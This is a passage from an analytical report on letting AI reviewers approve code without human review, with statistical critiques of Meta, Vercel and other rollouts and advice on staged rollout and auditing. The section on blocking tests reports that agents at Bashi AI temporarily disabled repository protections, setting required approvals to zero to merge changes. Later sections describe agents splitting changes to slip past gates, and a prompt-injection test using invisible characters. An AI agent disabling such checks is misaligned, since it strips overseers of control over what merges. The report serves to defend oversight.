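| Template's record | Incidents, reverts, rejections and merges over 60 days | 1,800 merges, no incidents, few reverts or rejections |
| Ban list and daily limit | Whether this template may merge another change today | Not banned, and 140 of today's 500 merges used |
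| Exclusions | Open-source code, financial reporting, additional reviews | None apply |
| Diff Risk Score | Whether the score falls in the safest 50% | 31st percentile, so it passes |
| AI reviewer | Safe categories, risk signals and confidence | Removal of unused code, no risk signal, confidence 9 out of 10 |
| Final validation | Deterministic checks, such as building the code | Passes |
| Delay | Whether a person rejects the change before it merges | Nobody objects, and it merges |

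A change can skip review only if the AI reviewer places every part of it in a safe category, such as formatting, documentation, added tests or refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged, and reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal disqualifies the change, whatever the confidence. Risk signals include a suspected bug, a security or performance problem, a large structural change, and a complexity score of 4 or more. Meta does not report how often reviewers would have accepted changes with a confidence of 8, so that score does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that a change is safe.

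If the same deletion, with the same risk score, came from a template outside the approved list, it would fail at P20. If a human wrote it, it would fail at P5. In either case, a person would have to review it. If a fixed transformation produced it, it would skip both the score and the AI reviewer.

Each stage can also pass a bad version of the change. Suppose another program looks up the date function by name while it runs, so a search for direct uses finds nothing. Deleting the function still looks like removing unused code, and the AI reviewer may rely on the same incomplete search. The template's record would help only if earlier deletions had gone wrong in the same way.

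Organisations within Meta can change these settings, and one relaxes the risk threshold for bots so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead. A team can tell what a RADAR-approved change passed only if it knows the settings in force at the time.

### What RADAR's results show

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes, about 25,000 a day at its peak, and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate. Both differences were statistically significant.

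Selection is a much more likely explanation, since RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. The 2023 test of the Diff Risk Score gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. The safer half of changes contained 11.5% to 15.4% of incidents, depending on the model, so its incident rate was between one eighth and one fifth of the riskier half's. Both halves went through Meta's usual process, so a large gap existed before anyone removed review from the safer half. P5 and P20 select even safer changes.

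The score alone doesn't fully explain the figure of one fiftieth, but RADAR also excludes sensitive code, favours sources with clean records, and accepts only changes that its AI reviewer considers safe. Deleting unused code or tidying imports would seldom cause an incident at any company. RADAR's AI review may also catch some faults that would have caused incidents, but the published figures aren't enough to separate that benefit from the effect of choosing easy changes.

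Meta could have reported these figures even if ending review caused more incidents. Suppose RADAR's changes would have had one hundredth of the usual incident rate with human review. If ending review doubled that rate, Meta would observe one fiftieth of the usual rate, which is what it reports.

The denominators are uncertain too. Meta defines reverts as merged changes that someone later reverted, but its results give the rate "out of RADAR reviewed diffs". That lowers the rate by including changes that never merged and so couldn't be reverted. If all the reverted changes were among the 331,720 that RADAR merged, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, then RADAR's rate should be divided by merges instead of reviews. This multiplies it by 1.61, which turns one third into about 0.54 and one fiftieth into about 1/31. These corrected figures would also be wrong if some of the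 reverted changes merged only after a person took over.

Meta reports ratios but no incident counts. At the 2023 average rate, 331,720 changes would cause about 560 incidents, and one fiftieth of that is about 11. The real count may differ, but it is probably small enough that a few extra incidents would noticeably change the ratio.

The claim about relaxing the threshold has less support. Meta concludes that moving it from the 25th to the 50th percentile increased automation "without degrading safety", but it reports no statistical test, no earlier approval rate to compare with the later 60.31%, and no comparison of incidents before and after. The safety figures beside the new approval rate are the same overall ratios, one third and one fiftieth, for all 535,290 changes.

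An overall incident rate can stay low even if the newly admitted changes have a much higher rate. Suppose 200,000 changes merged under the old threshold and caused two incidents, and another 50,000 qualified only under the new one and caused five. The new group's incident rate is ten times the old group's, but the combined rate is 0.0028%, one sixtieth of the 2023 average. Meta might reasonably accept the new group's rate, which is also low, but it would have to measure that group separately to know how many incidents the relaxation added.

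A percentile cutoff can also let riskier changes skip review without anyone relaxing it. If coding agents make the average change riskier and Meta recalculates the percentiles for the new mix of changes, the safest half will contain riskier changes than before.

RADAR apparently saved time, but one of the figures is impossible as written. Meta reports that the median time from publishing a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. The reduction is about 70% if Meta meant that human-reviewed changes took 3.3 times as long, or about 77% if it meant they took 330% longer. The reported 35% reduction in median time waiting for and undergoing review is possible. As with Customer.io's figures, though, the comparison favours automation because automation handles the simpler changes.

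Meta acknowledges that it did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that unmeasured differences could explain the results. The record shows that a large company can run such a system on hundreds of thousands of selected changes with few recorded incidents, but not that reviewing those changes was unnecessary.

### A comparison that would isolate review

To measure the effect of ending review, a team has to compare changes that differ only in whether a person reviewed them. It could do this with a randomised trial:

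1. Run every gate and keep only the changes that would merge automatically.
2. Assign half of them at random to merge at once, and send the other half to a reviewer who doesn't know that they passed.
3. Follow both halves for the same period and count incidents, reverts and later bug fixes.
4. Divide by all the changes assigned to each half, including those that reviewers sent back or authors abandoned.

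The last step prevents a new selection effect. If reviewers stop the worst changes in their half and the team counts only merged changes, the two halves are no longer comparable. Changes from one template that depend on each other or are nearly identical should also go to the same half.

A trial comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes would have to be very large. Suppose eligible changes cause one incident per 30,000 with review, and ending review doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 1.4 million changes, which would produce roughly 68 incidents. That is four times as many changes as RADAR had merged. Meta's experts judged in retrospect that reviewers would not have caught RADAR's incidents. Such a judgement doesn't require a large sample, but it can't replace a comparison.

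A smaller team can learn more from the reviewers' decisions. The gates would have let through every change that reviewers block in the reviewed half, so the share they block directly estimates the bad-pass rate. As with an audit, 300 carefully reviewed changes with no blocks would put that rate below 1%.

If a team can't randomise, it could compare code changes just below and just above the risk threshold. If the threshold is the 50th percentile, changes at the 49th and 51st percentiles have similar risk, but only those at the 49th skip review. This works only if nothing else about how changes are handled differs at the threshold, and it gives little evidence about changes far from it.

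Comparing a template's incident rate before and after it qualifies for automatic merging is less reliable. A template qualifies only after 60 days without an incident, so some qualify through luck, and their incident rate will tend to rise afterwards even if ending review has no effect.

### Adding a reviewer to the riskiest changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Meta at the other end of the risk scale. For five weeks, Meta took the 5% of changes with the highest risk scores, 15,794 in all, and randomly gave about half of them an additional recommended reviewer. The other half went through ordinary review. In the first group, a warning appeared if a change's author tried to merge it without approval from the additional reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could dismiss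 the warning by giving a reason, or clear it by adding a plan for undoing the change safely.

| Outcome | Relative difference with the new process |
|---|---|
| Authors abandoned the change | +13.09% |
| Final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Versions of the change | +4.89% |
| Time from publishing to merging | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |

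The extra attention seems to have led authors to rework or drop risky changes, while adding almost no time. Because Meta assigned the process at random, selection doesn't explain the differences. But the trial tested the reviewer and the warning together, so the reviewer's separate effect is unknown. In a second trial, on 5,372 changes, a better method of choosing the reviewer led to 9.94% more comments from that reviewer. It made no significant difference to how many changes authors abandoned or how many ended below the threshold.

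None of these outcomes measures incidents. A lower final score may mean that the author made the change safer, or only that the new version looks less like past changes that caused incidents. At the 2023 rates, changes this risky would cause about 140 incidents across both halves of the trial, enough to detect a reduction of roughly 40% but not a small one. Paraspatki and colleagues leave the link to incidents for future work.

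Reviewers' time is probably best spent on the riskiest changes. In the 2023 test, about one in 110 of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident, compared with one in 2,600 in the safer half. A reviewer who switches from the safer half to the riskiest 5% will therefore read about 23 times as many incident-causing changes per review, although risky changes probably take longer to read and the reviewer won't catch every fault. This is a better argument for RADAR than its low incident rate, but it holds only if reviewers spend the time saved on routine changes reviewing risky ones.

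## Moving from silent trial to merging without review

Once a team has chosen a risk class, it can end human review of that class in stages, so that people are still reading the changes when the gate's decisions first take effect.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limit that ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | A written plan with the limits for every stage | More bad passes than the plan allows | The engineers who run the gate |
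| Visible verdicts that engineers can dispute | The planned number of passed changes, few enough of which reviewers would block | Upheld disputes show that the gate passes too many bad changes | The owners of the affected code |
| Approval, with human review after merging | A test showing that the gate really blocks, and a way to undo every change in the class | Too many late objections, or one fault that does lasting harm | The owners of the code and someone outside the gate's team |
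| Approval, with audit samples only | The planned number of merges without reaching that limit | Too many bad changes in an audit, or audits that fall behind | The same people |
| Next risk class | A silent trial on changes from that class | The limits for that class | The owners of that class's code |

Moving a class of changes toward merging without review should require agreement, but any engineer on call should be able to return it to full review immediately, without first proving that the gate caused a problem.

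Once reviewers can see the gate's verdicts, their approvals are no longer independent evidence. A reviewer who sees that the gate has passed a change may read it less carefully, so agreement can rise even if the gate hasn't improved. The team can avoid this by hiding the verdict on a random tenth of changes and calculating the bad-pass rate from those alone. Disputes are a poor substitute because authors have little reason to dispute a pass.

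GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, has settings that suit this progression. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count towards the approvals a merge requires, but administrators can let Copilot give approvals that do, and limit them to certain file paths. A new commit cancels the approval.

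Reviewing every change after it merges gives teams their first chance to see how the gate performs when engineers and agents are writing changes to get past it. Teams will be tempted to skip this stage because it saves waiting time but no reviewer time. Reviewers need a deadline, such as the next working day, or changes will start to go unreviewed without anyone noticing.

A good record in one class does not justify skipping stages in the next. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one kind of action at a time, because hundreds of clean service restarts are not evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords and keys. She also recommends recording every proposed action, including those that people rejected, edited or left to time out. Otherwise, as with Meta's task templates, reviewers' corrections can make the agent look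 more reliable than it is. Jarmak mentions one practitioner's suggestion that an agent is ready for more authority when people approve about 95% of its proposals unedited, but notes that no measurement supports the figure.

### Writing the limits before the trial

A team should write down its limits before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on a gate will find reasons to excuse a bad one. In *Review is the bottleneck now*, North (2026) describes how Rewind, a backup software company, set objective criteria so that "nobody, including me, gets to advance this on enthusiasm".

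A usable limit gives a count, a period and a consequence. For example, the online shop could decide to return help pages to full review if reviewers object to three of the first 300 changes merged without prior review. The chance of returning to full review depends on how often the gate actually passes bad changes.

| True bad-pass rate | Chance of reaching the limit within 300 changes |
|---|---|
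| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

If the shop stopped at the first objection instead, it would have a 95% chance of stopping a gate with a 1% bad-pass rate, but also a 45% chance of stopping one with a 0.2% rate, which it might consider good enough for help pages. Calculating these chances in advance shows whether a limit could realistically stop a gate.

### Testing that the gate really blocks

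A change can sometimes merge even though a check has rejected it. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists three results that satisfy a required check: "success", "skipped" and "neutral". Suppose the shop requires a summary job that runs after its security scan. If the scan fails, GitHub skips the summary job, which may allow the change to merge. The shop can fix this by making the summary job run whatever happens to the scan, so that it can report the failure.

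Jarmak built an approval queue to hold actions that only a person could authorise, but an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts carried on when a component they needed was missing, which engineers call *failing open* because a broken check lets everything through.

At Bashi AI, a merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had no test run that began before the merge. Manji found that the script had read a combined status instead of the required check. Agents had also temporarily switched off the repository's protections while merging individual changes. In one case, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

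A team can look for such gaps in a copy of the repository that has the same settings but can't release anything:

1. Submit a change that the gate should reject, then try to merge it from an engineer's account, a coding agent's account and an administrator's account.
2. Make the gate crash, time out and return an unreadable answer. Each failure should block the change or send it to a person.
3. Get a harmless change approved, add a faulty commit, and try to merge it on the old approval.
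4. Try other routes, such as merging on a laptop and pushing the result, or using the agent's account to edit the gate's settings.
5. After each attempt, look in the main branch for the code instead of trusting the gate's log.

Once the gate is live, teams can also check it against repository records. Manji checked whether, before each merge, another account had approved the exact version that merged and tests had passed on that version. While people and agents were still suspending the rules, both conditions held for only 41 of 59 merges. Afterwards, they held for every merge into the main branch.

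### Vercel's rollout

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from April 2026, is the most detailed published account of such a rollout. The repository contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives more than 400 changes a week. Every change used to need a human approval, and changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Over half of the approvals came without comments, and 18% took under five minutes.

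Vercel built a classifier, based on Google's Gemini model, that labels each change high or low risk from its code, title and description. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high risk and need human review. Low-risk changes include styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are switched off. The model has to quote lines from the change before it gives a label, so that it bases the label on the code rather than the title.

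Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and changes to files with designated owners always need human review. Changes from untrusted authors, such as first-time contributors, also can't get automatic approval. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, a person reviews the change. Vercel calls this "fail-open", although engineers normally use that term for the opposite behaviour.

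The rollout had three phases:

1. The classifier labelled every change, but the labels had no effect on merging. Vercel compared them with its own assessment of risk and spent about three weeks revising the model's instructions until they met its accuracy thresholds.
2. The system posted each label and its reasons as a comment, with an "Incorrect?" link for disputes.
3. The system approved low-risk changes automatically. Engineers could still ask for a review.

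Vercel had decided beforehand to end the experiment if the share of reverted changes exceeded three times its 1.7% baseline, if rollbacks of deployed versions exceeded three times their own baseline, or if the team turned against the experiment. None of these happened. None of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of the 513 that engineers chose to have reviewed. The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours, and rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week. One rollback followed an incident, which was caused by a change that the classifier had marked high risk and a person had approved.

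### Testing Vercel's result

Vercel puts the highest plausible revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6%, close to the Wilson interval's upper limit of 0.57%. The company also concludes that "skipping review made no measurable difference", but its experiment was too small to have much chance of detecting one. If two of the 1,184 low-risk changes were going to be reverted whether or not they were reviewed, both would land in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. The data are also compatible with skipping review making reverts up to about four times as common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%, Vercel would have needed about 6,000 changes in each group.

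A larger sample of changes wouldn't have fixed the comparison, because engineers chose which changes to have reviewed. They may have chosen the ones they were unsure about, which would raise the revert rate in the reviewed group whether or not review works. Also, 70% of these voluntary reviews had no comments, so many of the reviewed changes may have received little more scrutiny than the others.

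Reviewer rejections are more informative than reverts. Vercel reports that reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk changes. If that is a share of all 1,184, it is about 11, or 2% of the 513 that anyone reviewed. If it is a share of the 513, it is about five. Either way, reviewers objected more often than anyone reverted a change. Reviewing a random sample of 300 of the 671 unreviewed changes would have let Vercel estimate its bad-pass rate properly.

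Vercel's classifier marked 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk. The other 7% and 8% could merge without review unless a fixed rule caught them. Vercel says it prefers unnecessary reviews to missed risks, but the classifier labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. That default is unsafe when the risk is outside that code, for example in another program that depends on the old behaviour. Vercel doesn't publish its accuracy thresholds for the silent phase, and it compared the labels with its own view of risk, not with the changes reviewers had blocked.

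The stopping limits were also too loose. The limit for reverts was 5.1%, three times a baseline of 1.7% that seems to cover all changes. Reviewed low-risk changes had a revert rate of 0.39%, so the limit was about 13 times their rate. Even if Vercel had applied it to the unreviewed changes alone, the experiment would have ended only after 35 of the 671 were reverted. The limit for rollbacks was 7.2 a week, which implies a baseline of 2.4 if it was also tripled, not the 2.8 that Vercel reports elsewhere.

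The 58% in the title can't be the share of all changes that skipped review during the experiment, because only 57% of low-risk changes skipped it and every high-risk change needed review. The figure may come from after the experiment, or may count only low-risk changes.

### Five other rollouts

Intercom and Assembled both sell customer support software. Intercom describes its own rollout in *AI is approving our pull requests*, and Assembled describes its own in *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026). Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, describes its rollout in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026). Vercel and Ona have a commercial interest in the result, because Vercel used its own AI products in its rollout and Ona sells the review automation that Stark describes.

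| Firm | Evidence before AI approvals counted | What AI may approve | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Tests on past changes, then a pilot of over 100 | Small changes; over 19% of all changes | No reverts in the pilot |
| Rewind | One week of trial verdicts, with at least 90% agreement | Low-risk changes outside protected files; about 40% of all changes | No reverts or incidents in about two weeks |
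| Ona | Two weeks of watching which reviews added nothing | Changes that meet six criteria | Much faster approval; no figures on faults |
| Customer.io | None stated | Changes below set levels of complexity and risk; over 60% of all changes | No incidents in over 500 changes |
| Assembled | A trial on test-only changes, then a small group whose results a team checked | Low-risk changes under 1,000 lines; 43% of merges | Reverts steady at 0.8% of all changes |

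None of these firms, nor Vercel, reports what share of the changes reviewers would have blocked its system caught.

Intercom's most striking revert rates compare AI-written code with human-written code, so they don't directly measure how well automatic approval works. For backend code, the rate was 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. For frontend code, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom's post treats this as a comparison between AI-written code that its automated system approved and human-written code that people approved. But over 93% of Intercom's changes are agent-driven, and only about 19% are approved automatically. If the revert figures cover a similar mix, people approved roughly 80% of the AI-written changes. The human-written changes may also be the difficult ones that engineers didn't want to give to an agent. The pilot is better evidence about automatic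 approval, but with no reverts in about 100 changes, the true rate could still be 3%. In the four weeks after the pilot, 497 more changes merged without a human reviewer, but Intercom doesn't give a separate revert rate for them.

Unlike most of these firms, Rewind set a numerical entry requirement, but it was weak. North reports that when people also reviewed a change the AI had approved, they agreed with the approval about 99% of the time, well above the required 90%. A 90% requirement allows a bad-pass rate of 10%, and at the online shop even a gate that passes every change would meet it. Rewind's system also posted its verdicts during the week of "shadow mode", so reviewers could see them before deciding.

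At about 40 changes a day, Rewind's AI would have approved roughly 220 changes over the two weeks, so seeing no reverts is compatible with a revert rate of up to 1.4%. Many of these changes were one-line updates to a new version of an internal library that the library's own tests had already covered. North expects the AI to approve a smaller share of changes as the system takes on more new code, and calls the early results directional.

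Ona chose its criteria by looking for changes where "the human reviewer added nothing beyond approval". Some of those reviewers may not have read the change. A change qualifies if it has fewer than 1,000 edited lines and doesn't touch any of the listed sensitive areas, which include database structure, access rules and infrastructure. An engineer must still press the merge button but needn't review the code. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of merges in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149. If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, the number of faults would also have roughly tripled, so the lack of revert or incident figures is a serious omission.

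Assembled's rollout comes closest to the staged procedure. The company began with changes that touched only tests, but there were just a handful a week. It then built a system in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each review a change separately, and a third agent applies the approval policy. During a trial with a small group of engineers, the team that owned the policy judged every change itself and compared its decisions with the system's. The system was much too strict, so the team relaxed it, expanded it to everyone, and checked approvals daily at first and less often later.

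Wang also reports that engineers began shaping their changes to fit the policy, a problem that a silent trial can't reveal. Some of this helped, as when they wrote better descriptions and split up large changes. But if a policy is too loose, people will send work through it to avoid close review. Assembled therefore tracks each engineer's approval rate and talks to the heaviest users. Its revert rate has stayed steady, but that rate covers all merges, so it doesn't show how the automatically approved ones did. Wang also says the period is too short to be conclusive.

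These rollouts also give some evidence on whether reviewers use the time they save on risky changes. At Vercel, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. That higher figure seems to come from the phase with visible labels, when people still reviewed everything. If so, the labels may have prompted the concerns. Assembled merged 3.5 times as many large changes as before it adopted agents. At Customer.io, according to Bates, high-risk changes took about a day to approve, longer than the old median for all changes. That doesn't show that approvals of high-risk changes slowed down, because difficult changes probably always took longer.

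### A promotion decision with invented numbers

Suppose the shop has run its gate silently for six months on 2,000 changes while reviewers judged each one carefully. Before the trial, it decided that a class of changes could move on to visible verdicts only if the true bad-pass rate was very probably below 1%, or below 0.1% for payments. It also set how many passed changes it would examine in each class.

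| Class | Required result | Result after six months | Highest plausible bad-pass rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page wording | At most 1 bad change in 475 passed | 1 in 475 | 1.0% | Move to visible verdicts |
| Renamed functions | At most 1 bad change in 475 passed | 0 in 180 | 1.7% | Continue the silent trial |
| Payments | No bad changes in 3,000 passed | 0 in 62 | 4.7% | Keep human review |

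Help pages only just meet the requirement. The person responsible for them reads the one miss, a page that promised customers 60 days to return a product instead of 30. The shop can correct the page in minutes and honour the promise for anyone who relied on it, so she accepts the result. If the page had given unsafe instructions for using a product, she could have refused even though the number of misses met the requirement.

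After a month of visible verdicts and a successful blocking test, the shop starts merging help pages before review. Reviewers object to one of the first 300, which is below the limit of three, so the shop switches to auditing samples.

Renamed functions have had a lower rate of bad changes than help pages, but there are still too few renames to justify merging them without review. An engineer suggests combining the two classes, which would give one bad change in 655 and a highest plausible rate of 0.7%. That figure would mostly describe help pages. At the current pace, the shop needs about ten more months to reach 475 renames. It could also decide that renames aren't worth a separate class and keep reviewing them.

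The gate has no misses on payments changes either, but it has passed only 62 of them, and collecting 3,000 would again take decades. Jarmak reaches the same conclusion about rare, serious failures: for some actions, a team's own record can't justify more autonomy, even if every result so far has been good. The gate can still comment on payments changes, but a person has to approve them.

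## Auditing the checks after review ends and bringing review back

The shop's figures for help pages come from a trial of one gate on one coding agent's work, in the codebase as it was then. The gate, the agent and the codebase can each change within weeks, and the measured bad-pass rate may then be wrong even though every check still passes.

### Why calibration expires

A new coding model makes different mistakes from the old one. Because the labelled set contains the old model's mistakes, the gate can score as well as before on that set while missing more of the new faults. Replacing the reviewing model changes the gate. The new reviewer may find more bugs overall but miss some that the old one caught, as Yang and colleagues found.

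Ona's policy treats a change of reviewing model as a material change. Stark writes that the company's head of product design and engineering must also approve any edit to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the reviewer's prompt. In the same post, Stark argues that governance matters more than the model, and that a team can swap the model and "the system still works". The policy is the safer guide because, although the approval procedure would work with any model, nobody knows the new model's miss rate until the team measures it.

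Small edits to a check can add up to a large change. At Rewind, engineers mark the AI reviewer's comments as useful or not, and a manager or technical lead reads a weekly summary and may suppress a noisy kind of finding. North explains that each suppression lapses after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. Some such limit is necessary because engineers complain about false alarms but can't complain about warnings that never appeared, so their complaints mostly lead to more suppression.

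The code can also become too risky for its risk class. If the shop's help pages start to display a customer's recent orders, an edit in the help-page folder can reveal private data, which is a risk the old record doesn't cover.

Finally, agents and engineers learn which changes pass without human review. An agent that keeps notes between tasks might record that new database queries go to a person for review, and then reuse an unsuitable old query, without intending to deceive anyone. Stark reports that Ona's engineers began to write smaller, more focused changes because large ones were more likely to need human review. Smaller changes are easier to read, but a risky change split into three may pass as three harmless ones. A cluster of changes just under Ona's limit of 1,000 lines would be a reason to look more closely.

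### Events that return a class to silent trial

A risk class should go back to a silent trial when:

- the coding agent gets a new model, new tools or a much wider range of tasks
- the AI reviewer or risk classifier gets a new model, including one that the provider updates without notice
- an edit to the gate's prompt, rules, threshold or exceptions changes its verdicts on the held-back labelled set
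- code in the class gains access to more sensitive data, to money or to an action that nobody can undo
- the team adopts a language, framework or library that the labelled set doesn't cover
- an audit or incident reveals a kind of fault that the labelled set lacks.

Changing a model needn't stop all automatic merging. When the reviewing model changes, the old gate can keep controlling merges while the new one only logs its verdicts. People then read the code changes on which the two verdicts differ and a random sample of those that pass both gates. When the coding model changes, the team can send only the new model's work to human reviewers. Both methods require a log of which model and prompt produced each code change and each verdict.

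### Designing the continuing audit

This list won't cover every change in the gate or the code, so the team also needs a permanent audit. Each week, a program randomly samples the changes the gate passed. It samples small or dangerous classes at a higher rate, and the team weights the results to correct for this.

Auditors shouldn't know whether the gate passed a change, but they can easily infer it if the audit queue contains only passed changes. The team can avoid this by mixing in the changes that the gate blocked, which someone has to read anyway. It should also delay merging each sampled change until the auditor decides. An auditor who knows that a change merged last week and nothing broke may dismiss a doubt about it, and the delay also keeps any fault the auditor finds from reaching users.

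After months of sound changes, auditors may stop looking carefully. Suppose the bad-pass rate rises from 1% to 2% while the share of bad changes that auditors notice falls from 60% to 30%. The audit result is 0.6% both times. Planting known faults among the audited changes reveals the decline in what auditors notice. If auditors catch 12 of 20 planted faults in a quarter, their catch rate is about 60%, and an audit result of 1% suggests a true rate of about 1.7%. With so few planted faults, the catch rate could be from 39% to 78%, and real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

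Natural faults are too rare to measure a check's detection rate reliably. Jarmak gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

The gate needs its own planted tests. Vercel runs three attacks on its classifier at every deployment, including one that hides instructions in invisible characters, and the classifier must withstand all three. Every quarter, Rewind formally reviews revert rates, incidents, engineers' overrides and a sample of the AI reviewer's comments. The comments may show that the reviewer has become harsher or vaguer, but it leaves no comment on a fault it misses, so people also have to read changes that it passed.

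### How long an audit takes to notice a change

Suppose the shop has grown, and its gate now passes 400 changes a week in the classes that skip review. Auditors read 50 of them, which takes about 12 hours. The bad-pass rate then rises from 0.5%, which the shop accepts, to 2%.

At 50 audits a week, auditors would expect to find one bad change a month at the old rate and one a week at the new rate. The shop counts bad changes in blocks of 300 audits, which take six weeks, and raises an alarm as soon as the count in a block reaches four.

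| True bad-pass rate | Chance of an alarm within four weeks | Chance of an alarm within six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 7% |
| 2% | 57% | 85% |

If the rise comes at the start of a block, the shop will probably notice within four weeks, but there is a 15% chance that the block will end without an alarm. If the rise comes halfway through, the chance of an alarm by the end of that block is only about half. If the rate doesn't rise, the shop should expect a false alarm about once every two years.

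The gate passes eight bad changes a week at the new rate, so a slow audit is expensive.

| Changes audited each week | Weeks to complete a block | Bad changes passed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 240 |
| 25 | 12 | 96 |
| 50 | 6 | 48 |
| 100 | 3 | 24 |

These figures assume that auditors notice every bad change, and they cover all the classes together. The shop's gate passed 180 renamed functions in six months, about seven a week, so a block of 300 from that class alone would take 43 weeks even if auditors read every one. For a class this small, the shop can't rely on auditors to notice a change in time and must depend more on the list of events above.

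### Other warning signs

| Sign | When it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bad change in an audit | Usually days after submission, though a trend takes weeks | Faults that auditors also overlook |
| Rollback of a release | Minutes to days | Faults that don't visibly disrupt the service |
| Revert | Hours to months | Faults that someone repairs with a new change |
| Incident | Minutes to years | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
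| Repeated fixes to the same code | Weeks to months | Faults that nobody has touched yet |

A rollback can also undo several changes at once, and repeated fixes may only mean that the requirements changed. Teams therefore have to do some tracing before these signs are useful. Vercel used its activity log to match each rollback to the change that triggered it. Rewind's system searches incident reports for references to changes and shows whether the AI reviewer had approved those changes.

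Counting reverts takes no extra work, and at high volume the counts are fairly informative. If the shop eventually reverts one bad change in ten, a rise in bad changes from 0.5% to 2% would increase reverts from about one every five weeks to about four every five weeks. An audit of 40 changes a week would find bad changes at the same rates. But the revert figure arrives later, and it can fall because engineers have started to repair faults instead of reverting the changes that caused them.

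### Narrowing, pausing and ending automatic approval

The shop could adopt rules like these:

| Response | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The faults share a source, such as one task template or folder | Changes from that source go back to human review |
| Pause | Four bad changes in an audit block, a gate that failed to block, audits two weeks behind, or auditors who catch fewer than half of the planted faults | The whole class goes back to human review while the team looks for the cause |
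| End | Lasting harm, a second justified pause within six months, or no explanation for the faults | The class keeps human review and would need a new silent trial to leave it |

An audit alarm may be false, so it should lead only to a pause in unreviewed merging. If the alarm is real, the team also has to review the changes that have already merged. At 400 changes a week, six weeks of merges is 2,400 changes, so the team should start with those that resemble the known faults.

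If each review takes 15 minutes, bringing back review for 400 changes a week takes 100 hours of reviewers' time. A team that has been spending those hours on other work can't free them up immediately. It should limit how many changes its agents submit during a pause, or the reviewers will hurry and their approvals will mean little. Reviewers may also no longer know the code well. Czerwonka and colleagues found that comments from people new to an area were half as likely to be useful as comments from people reviewing it for the third time.

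Data from Bashi AI gives a rough idea of the delay. Until late September 2026, its administrators could merge without anyone's approval, and most merges happened that way. After the company began requiring approval, the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Manji doesn't attribute the rise to the rule alone, because in the same weeks the company also changed its tests, merged changes one at a time and worked through a backlog.

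### The reports about Amazon

None of the firms whose rollouts are described above has reported ending automatic approval. The best-known reports of a company adding human approval are about Amazon, which disputes them.

On 10 March 2026, managers and engineers in Amazon's retail business met to discuss recent outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. A document prepared for the meeting had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

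The reports describe two different new rules. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages. Know Details*, which draws on *Business Insider*, describes a temporary rule for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Two people would have to review each change to these systems, and engineers would have to document it more fully. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called this "controlled friction".

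Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. This denial contradicts the *Financial Times* version but might be compatible with the *Business Insider* version, since a rule for every change to a critical system doesn't single out engineers who use AI.

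Amazon's case is relevant to how a team should bring review back, although no report says that Amazon had previously let these changes merge unreviewed, so it isn't an example of automatic approval failing. If Amazon's account is right, a rule that covered only code labelled as AI-written would have missed the engineer who acted on bad advice. The 5 March outage, which lost 6.3 million orders according to NDTV, reportedly followed a change that someone deployed outside the formal approval process, where a second reviewer couldn't have stopped it. Restored review should therefore cover a whole risk class, whoever wrote the code, and the team should repeat the blocking tests when it switches review back on.

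### What an approval record can prove

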